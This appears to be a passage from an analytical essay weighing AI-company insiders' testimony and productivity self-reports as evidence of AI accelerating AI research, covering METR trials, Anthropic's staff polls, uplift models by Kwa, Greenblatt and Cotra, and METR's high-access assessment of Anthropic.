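The left-hand bracket is the value of the first expert's opinion, and the right-hand bracket is what the second expert adds. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1, and the second expert adds nothing. Someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are just as likely to follow when H is false as when it is true. The second opinion counts only if its holder has some chance of noticing an error that the first expert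 missed.

How much insiders' testimony should move an outsider depends heavily on how independent the insiders are. If an outsider has a 20% prior and one insider's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, that testimony raises belief to 29%. Ten fully independent insiders would multiply the odds by 1.6 ten times, or about 110, and raise belief to 96%. If the other nine merely repeat the first, belief stays at 29%. If each of the nine multiplies the odds by 1.1, belief reaches about 49%.

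Colleagues at an AI company rarely follow each other blindly, but they are all studying the same training curve, which limits what their agreement can show. Suppose a steep curve would appear with probability 0.8 if the forecast were true and 0.5 if it were false, and that staff warn others only when they see a steep curve. One warning establishes that the curve is steep. Nine more remove any doubt that the first person misread it, but the likelihood ratio for the forecast stays at 1.6.

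Evidence from a different company would add more, since it comes from different training runs. OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's AECI scores are only partly independent signs of rapid progress, because the companies use similar methods and their staff know one another. The more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills are good evidence that both companies have powerful unreleased models. On the question of when AI will drive its own improvement, their testimony may be worth closer to that of two or three independent witnesses than twenty-four.

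Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail if, for example, an engineer defers to a colleague about a sixth training run because the colleague predicted the last five correctly. The engineer has added no new analysis, but an outsider who did not know the colleague's record now has some reason to think the colleague reliable. An outsider can therefore learn from agreement inside a company whom the staff trust, though this is still much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations.

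### Forecasts that reach further ahead

Private evidence about the present can quickly become less useful as a forecast reaches further ahead. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that a chip shortage, a new law, a training method that stops working or something else makes today's trend irrelevant. The chance that the trend still matters is then 70% after one year, 34% after three and 17% after five. An insider who has seen the trend early has an advantage in forecasting next year's models, but very little in forecasting those of 2031. The 30% is again illustrative, but the chance would keep falling each year with any steady rate of disruption.

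Recursive self-improvement might be an exception. The effects of a good year fade in an ordinary industry but compound in a feedback loop, so a small early difference in research speed could decide whether take-off comes in two years or in ten. If so, the present speedup is more informative about the distant future than the simple model allows. But this argument assumes that the loop will be strong enough for gains to compound. Much of the disagreement between insiders and sceptics is about that assumption, which today's data cannot confirm.

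How much weight private evidence deserves also depends on the length of the forecast. The title of Mowshowitz's post refers to 2027, only a year or so ahead, and private evidence should count for a good deal over that period. An insider who predicts take-off in the mid-2030s is relying much more on general views about technology, which outsiders can assess for themselves.

### Do people join because they already believe?

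Insiders may have joined the companies because they already held their views, whereas we have so far assumed that they formed those views after seeing the private evidence. If they held the views first, a survey of staff would find those views widespread even if the private evidence were unremarkable.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most direct material on this, from interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies (defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. The interviewers asked how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what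 the risks were.

The groups agreed on some points. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Most described AI first becoming very good at coding and then taking over more and more of the research. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

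The researchers disagreed about whether major obstacles lay ahead. Most of those at companies thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought the availability of data might cap progress.

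Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. According to their abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. But in the body of the paper, only ten of the 20 people who answered clearly expected companies to keep such models internal, while four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. The figure of 17 presumably includes some people whose answers were mixed or unclear. Those who expected secrecy mostly argued that a release would help competitors, or that scarce computing power would be worth more in the company's own research. Ten interviewees mentioned the companies' need for revenue and investment as a reason to release. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders will have to rely on testimony more often.

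The interviews contain evidence for two explanations of the divide. A former company researcher gave the database expert's explanation, attributing the divide to "having first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and recalling that arguments against further progress had repeatedly turned out to be false. But company researchers also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies, which is a selection effect. Every company researcher reported regular discussions of self-improvement at work, and some said that their leaders encouraged these discussions, so colleagues probably reinforce one another's views as well.

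Academia also selects for certain views on an intelligence explosion. One professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student feared being taken for a crackpot for raising the subject. A company researcher had the impression that academics who discussed it risked losing funding. Sceptical academics' views are therefore not independent of one another either, so an outsider cannot treat academics as a neutral group and attribute their whole disagreement with company insiders to bias in the companies.

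The sample is too small and too unusual to settle which explanation matters more. Only 25 of the 182 people invited (14%) took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The first author alone developed the themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before the acceleration of 2026. Above all, they recorded people's views at only one moment, so we can't tell from them what the seven company researchers believed before they were hired.

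### How much selection weakens the testimony

To illustrate the effect of selection, suppose that private evidence would convince half of a company's staff if the forecast were true and a tenth if it were false. If nobody had a view on the forecast before joining, an employee's belief in it would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Learning that one randomly chosen employee believes the forecast would then raise the outsider's probability from 20% to 56%.

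Now suppose that 60% of staff already believed the forecast when they joined and never changed their minds, and that the evidence affects the other 40% as before. If the forecast is true, 60% + 20% = 80% of staff believe it. If it is false, 60% + 4% = 64% do. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.25, and the outsider's belief rises only to 24%. The private evidence is as good as before, but the outsider learns less about it from staff opinion because most staff would believe the forecast either way.

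A defender of the insiders can reply that people have reasons for the views they bring to a company. Someone who understands the technology well may see early that it is moving fast and join for that reason. Someone who thinks the danger is real may join to reduce it. In both cases the belief reflects some skill in reading public evidence, so it should be more common if the forecast is true. To continue the example, suppose that 60% of staff would arrive as believers if the forecast were true but only 40% if it were false. The share who end up believing is then 80% or 46%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 and the outsider's belief rises to 30%. Selection makes the testimony much weaker, but it still counts as evidence. Part of its remaining weight comes from the skill as analysts that these people had before they saw anything secret, and an outsider who has already deferred to them for that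 skill should not count it again.

An outsider can learn more from how far an insider's view has moved than from where it ended up. Suppose an engineer thought take-off 60% likely before joining a company and 80% likely a year later. The engineer's odds rose from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. An outsider who trusts the engineer's reasoning can apply the same factor to their own 20% and arrive at 40%. A colleague who was at 80% on the first day and is still there sounds just as confident, but gives the outsider no reason to move. One weakness of this method is that colleagues' mood, as well as the company's data, may have moved the engineer. Visiting evaluators are less exposed to that mood.

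Former employees offer another comparison because they keep what they learned but no longer spend every day among believers. In the interviews, most current staff thought the path to automated research was clear, while the four former company researchers had mixed views. Belief might fade after people leave, or doubters might be more likely to quit, but four people are too few to tell. Companies could produce much better evidence by recording new employees' forecasts before they see any private data, then asking them again a year later.

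## Can staff tell how much AI speeds up their own research?

An employee who feels four times as productive has evidence about AI's effect on research only if the feeling is accurate. METR ran the best-known test of this between February and June 2025, in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, split into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the assignment was random, METR could attribute a consistent difference in completion times to AI.

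Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Forecasts made before the trial ranged from a 24% to a 40% speed-up, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview with one of the researchers. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had made them 20% faster.

A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Staff at AI companies have to guess too, and many are losing the experience of coding without AI that would help them. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code themselves.

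### The follow-up trial

A second METR trial did not find the slowdown again. It began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that write and run code on their own, and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, since the confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

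METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of it. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusal more common. People who run several agents at once also can't easily say how long any one task took.

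In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data. The average speedup was 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers apparently had some idea where AI would help, even if they were poor at estimating how much.

METR now accepts in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, but it no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure the effect. The 2025 finding about self-knowledge comes from older tools and from people with less practice at using them, so today's AI company staff may be better judges of their own speedup. But nobody can establish that without a reliable measurement to compare their beliefs with.

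### What the companies count

Companies can avoid some of these problems by counting output instead of asking for opinions. Anthropic's staff most often quote Claude's share of the company's code, which rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. Anthropic defines this as the share of lines merged into production code (the code that runs its products and systems) that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is cautious, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining 20% includes code that other software generated automatically.

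The share of lines Claude writes still doesn't measure how much of the work it does. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what to change and then have Claude write all thousand lines. According to a guess in a post from Redwood Research, even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

Another of Anthropic's figures is closer to what outsiders want to know. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the share of research and development work "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. ABC News defined it more loosely, requiring Claude to complete only most of a task, and the rest of such a task can still take a researcher an afternoon. The paper's number comes from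 Anthropic, and some of its authors work there, so it is not an independent check.

Even on the stricter wording, 26% corresponds to a modest speedup. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time, and the rest went no faster, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The calculation also assumes that staff would otherwise have done those tasks themselves.

OpenAI published its own counts in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long agents ran, regardless of how much they achieved. Agents still needed help with harder tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were also running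 more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had far more computing power. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as much as these numbers.

### The fourfold claim

Anthropic also asks staff how much more productive AI makes them, and publishes the answers in system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it surveyed 16 people, whose estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Different jobs explain some of that spread, but some of it probably comes from people interpreting the question differently. That same month, Amodei said on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. He and the staff could both have been right, since he seems to have meant the pace of the company's work as a whole.

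The fourfold figure came from a poll of 130 research staff about Mythos Preview. Anthropic first published it as "productivity uplift" without saying exactly what that meant. Favaro and Clark later explained that the comparison was with having no AI, on the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. They also conceded that many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

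Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt prefers to measure serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster Anthropic's technical staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing all AI assistance. A true value of four would mean that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff got four hours of work out of every hour.

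Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and put the real figure at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. These are low-confidence guesses that draw on conversations with Anthropic employees and on using the model. Greenblatt also believed that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail had estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, the median answer in a quick poll was well above the considered estimates of better-informed staff at the same company.

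Greenblatt is open to the possibility of rapid AI progress. Firm evidence of a fourfold acceleration would have cut Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that can take over coding at an AI company from four years to about 1.3 years. The vagueness was frustrating because a well-defined measurement could have changed minds on both sides. Greenblatt welcomed the further details about the poll that Anthropic published in its next system card.

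### A survey that leaned the other way

Self-reports can also make AI look weaker than it is. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools, and reported that none believed it could.

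METR examined the survey in March and April 2026, with access to the questions and some private background, and reported its findings in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw none would have given the same answer. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question sat in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both the opening line and the question's placement might nudge people towards low answers.

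Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, but none of the other eleven, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

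METR considered the survey weak evidence. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review but did not.

In these surveys, people asked how much a new model helps them may give answers that are too high, and people asked to help rule out a danger may give answers that are too low. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the problem by discounting everything insiders say about AI's abilities. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published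 in November, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Working backwards from the code

Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from that figure how much AI had increased a researcher's total output, without asking anyone how productive they felt.

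The simplest version treats research output *Y* as a product of code *C* and everything else *N*, with each weighted by its share of working time before AI:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so β = 0.5. If AI multiplies the amount of code they produce by *M* = 8 and does nothing for the rest of the job, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

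This formula assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the formula above. It is lower for things that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes, and higher for things that can replace each other, such as butter and margarine. Nobody knows the value for AI research. Kwa's main finding is that it hardly matters here. For values of σ near 1, the uplift *U* changes by roughly

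Δ ln *U* ≈ β(1 − β) × [−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that, so the term is only 0.08.

If extra code is of little use without other work (σ = 0.5), researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become about 23 times faster. That would free a lot of time for the rest of the job, and their uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute for other work (σ = 3), researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so coding would need to be only about four times faster to produce the same amount. Their uplift would then be 3.07.

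The argument is much weaker on whether eight times as much code is eight times as much useful code. AI may take more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, Kwa's central value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4. With that figure, a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Staff may also be writing code that is barely worth having, or writing it because working with agents is fun. Kwa allowed for all this and settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

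A crude correction to the staff poll gives a figure close to Kwa's. Developers in 2025 thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 gives about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same proportional error from different people with better tools, so the agreement may be luck.

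Kwa's figure of 2.5 is still well above Greenblatt's 1.55, and timing explains little of the difference. In the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview was new, Anthropic's staff were merging 5.8 times as much code as before, which gives an uplift of 2.4 under the simple formula. The disagreement is mostly about how much the extra code is worth. Anthropic could investigate the code's value by examining what its staff merged, which outsiders cannot do.

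### From personal uplift to research speedup

Even if everyone agreed on the personal uplift, Amdahl's law would make the research speedup smaller. Take a project of 100 days with an invented split: 60 days of labour and 40 of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the labour 12 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 5 and the project takes 45:

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/12) = 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2

Waiting now fills 89% of the schedule, so making the labour 24 times faster would raise the overall speedup only to about 2.4.

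In a real company, some of the gain is lost before it reaches the training runs. A researcher who codes much faster still has to read and interpret results. When one team speeds up, its work can pile up waiting for a slower one, as it did with Anthropic's code reviewers. Teams also compete for the same chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues add that a single training run can last three months or more, and that extra research effort brings diminishing returns as people duplicate one another's work and use up the easier ideas.

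The 100-day example is too pessimistic in assuming that the company never reorganises. Staff can start a second project while the first one trains, or replace one large experiment with several small ones. Kwa therefore uses a more flexible formula from Greenblatt, in which research speed is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays constant, a personal uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times faster, and an uplift of about 3.5 is needed to double its speed.

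Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling are much higher. When criticising the fourfold claim, Greenblatt put it at around 5x, and thought that a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, implied about 8x. Anthropic had written that a doubling would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift than it observed, which would be about 40x if the poll is right. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate.

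If research speed is proportional to personal uplift raised to a fixed power *a*, and an uplift of *u* doubles research speed, then *a* = ln 2 / ln *u*. A fourfold uplift then speeds up research by a factor of 4^*a*. The last column of the table below uses this formula, except for the figure taken directly from Greenblatt.

| Estimate | Personal uplift needed to double research speed | Research speedup if personal uplift is 4 |
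|---|---|---|
| Kwa, with Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt, at Redwood Research | 5 | 1.75 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads it | 8 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, taken literally | 40 | 1.3 |

So even if staff were exactly right about being four times as productive, outsiders who knew this would still be unsure whether research was going 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. In April Anthropic wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its overall progress, which is consistent with a fourfold uplift only if labour matters less to research than Kwa assumes. Otherwise, either the fourfold figure was too high or research was already going twice as fast. When METR later estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic, it had far more evidence to use than staff polls.

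### Cheaper work changes which work gets done

People also use AI to take on tasks they would once have skipped, which the arithmetic so far has left out. Under Kwa's model, this must have happened at Anthropic. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of everyone's time, code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became. The eightfold rise in code output means staff now produce far more code for each unit of other work.

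This makes answers to "How much faster are you?" easy to misinterpret. Suppose an engineer's core work for the week would take five days by hand. With AI it takes four, and on the fifth day the engineer has AI build a data dashboard that would have taken 15 days by hand. The week's output would have taken 20 days without AI, so the engineer can honestly claim to be four times faster. But the engineer would never have built the dashboard without AI. If the dashboard is worth half a day of core work, the week's output is worth 5.5 days of core work instead of 5, a 10% gain in value.

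These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has a real case of the same kind. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Favaro and Clark say the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so although the fixes made those errors a thousand times rarer, they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic asked staff about "projects they would have been working on regardless," presumably to exclude such cases, but it is hard to be sure that all 130 people applied that condition when answering a quick poll.

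METR (2026) tested how much the wording matters by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. When METR asked three questions about the value of their work instead, the median gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. Two of these questions should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't, so people found value hard to judge as well. The value figures may also be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check public results for two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

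METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial and had learned to distrust their impressions. METR leans weakly towards that explanation, though AI may also help less with the work its staff do. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from representative.

Staff can also underestimate how much AI helps their research. AI may let a researcher attempt something valuable that they couldn't have attempted even with unlimited time, and a question about time saved wouldn't measure that benefit.

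### Which self-reports deserve weight

Staff are most reliable about events they witnessed. For example, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to investigate a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. An outsider has good reason to accept that account, but less reason to accept the accompanying estimate that the work would normally have taken two or three days.

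Changes in behaviour are also informative, because people can report them without imagining a world without AI. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Developers turned down work at $50 an hour because they would have had to do it without AI. This is strong evidence that people find the tools useful, but it can't be converted into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

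Trends in self-reported speedup deserve more weight than the absolute figures, provided that the same people answer the same question each time. Someone who always overestimates their gains by 50% will still report a doubling correctly. Anthropic's published surveys don't quite allow this comparison, because the company asked 16 people about Opus 4.6 and 130 about Mythos Preview. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers than people judging their own work.

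The fourfold figure deserves much less weight. It is decent evidence that Anthropic's researchers were getting substantially more done by March 2026, and a personal uplift by a factor of 1.5 to 3 would be consistent with both the poll and its critics' arguments. It provides little evidence of how fast the models were improving. The February survey deserves even less weight as evidence that a model could not do something, given its wording and the lowest probability it let people choose.

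Outsiders can also make some measurements without relying on what staff say about their own work. Epoch AI analysed the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the estimates put that person's output at more than 24 hours of unaided work. This method still measures time rather than value, so an unneeded feature counts as much as a useful one that would take just as long to build.

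## What did outside evaluators find when Anthropic let them in?

On 5 November 2026 METR published a high-access assessment of Anthropic, meaning that the company showed the outside evaluators non-public data and let them question its staff. The assessment comes closer than any staff poll to testing the insiders' claim, because if private evidence drives insiders' forecasts, outsiders who see it should move some way towards the insiders' view. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier.

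### What the evaluators saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

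The evaluators worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In a separate exercise the same summer, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to that model, with its written reasoning visible, and METR set it tasks such as an open-ended research project and a contest to train a small language model quickly. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risk.

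The autumn evaluators saw the figures behind the insiders' forecasts, but they did not work with the models every day, an experience staff often cite. This had an advantage, because they could not be swayed directly by working with an impressive model. But they relied on Anthropic's own scores for models they had not tried.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information from the published text. Brinsa writes that the access nonetheless exceeded METR's expectations. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed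 the member's work.

### How fast the models were improving

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The original index treats each benchmark as an exam with its own difficulty. For a model of capability *C* and a benchmark of difficulty *D*, it predicts a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model four units better scores 98%. A fifth unit adds only about one percentage point, so an easy benchmark can no longer tell strong models apart. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Fitting the equation to many models and benchmarks at once puts all the models on one scale, even if they did not all take the same tests.

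METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. At a ratio of 1.9, the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on how METR assumes difficulty is distributed across tasks, since nobody can directly compare the size of a point at the top of the scale with one at the bottom. A rise from 175 to 180 equals a rise from 150 to 155 only under the index's assumptions. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of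 these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration is a measurement error, whereas a difference in tuning would affect how well the index compares companies.

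The choice of comparison period could also make the later rise look larger than it was, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. But Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on several measures around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Most of METR's comparison period falls after that, so it was not especially slow for the industry as a whole.

METR drew on the index and on evidence that Anthropic redacted to reach its overall judgement of "around twice the rate". It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3 times the old rate, a year's worth of earlier progress takes about nine months, and at three times it takes four. The team was not unanimous. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade clearly, and so excludes work such as deciding which experiment to run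 next. METR was also uncertain how far gains on benchmarks carry over to wider abilities.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration. Using more chips can speed up a company's progress only if its training compute grows faster than before, because steady growth was already contributing to the earlier trend. For example, if training compute tripled every year in both periods and each tripling added five points to the index, compute would contribute five points a year throughout and could not explain a rise from 15 points a year to 29.

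Outsiders later got some support for METR's finding. In December, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which does not suggest a sudden surge in training compute. But METR's finding is about training runs, and a company that gives its researchers more chips for experiments may also find better methods sooner, without any help from AI.

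METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. If the rate of improvement had gone from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. METR thought that other factors had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told the evaluators that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, so an outsider who wanted to defer to them would have to choose which of them to believe.

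The AI was mostly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that the AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon. METR's findings therefore do not show that Anthropic had reached recursive self-improvement in the strict sense of AI building its own successor.

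The staff's own impressions were much more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, they voted by emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their work, and the average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The October figure is three times the one from March, but the company ran the two polls so differently that the rise may be a poor measure of how much changed in between.

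A twelvefold personal uplift is less inconsistent with a twofold research speedup than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would need to be for Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they must more than double their pace to double the total. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.
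2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, the speedup in methods is the square root of the speedup in labour. Researchers would then need to be between 4 and 9 times faster.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about 10.

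If better methods used to supply two-thirds of progress and compute the other third, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If each supplied half, methods must improve 3 times as fast.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits surprisingly well with the staff's 12. The agreement only weakly supports either number. Kwa, Greenblatt and others had estimated earlier in the year how uplift converts into research speed, and their estimates would turn a true uplift of 12 into a research speedup of between 1.6 and 4. So the Slack polls would have been compatible with almost any result METR might have reported.

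### What the private data added

Some of the acceleration was visible in public models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at those models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. A single leap and a lasting acceleration can look alike for a while. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a larger kind of model adds a one-time jump of 10. That year they rise by 25 points, 1.7 times the normal amount, although the underlying rate has not changed.

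Models that come after the jump can show whether it began a lasting acceleration, because scores would then keep rising faster than before. Anthropic had such models but had not released them. METR dated each one from the day it became available to most of the company's employees, so that it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. With these models included, a lasting acceleration looked more plausible than a single jump.

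Mowshowitz describes the additional internal models as raising the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's system card for one of its Haiku models, while METR produced the 1.9 figure. The two may differ in method as well as in the models they cover, so the difference of 0.2 is not a reliable measure of what the hidden models contributed. The 1.7 figure is also well inside METR's confidence interval.

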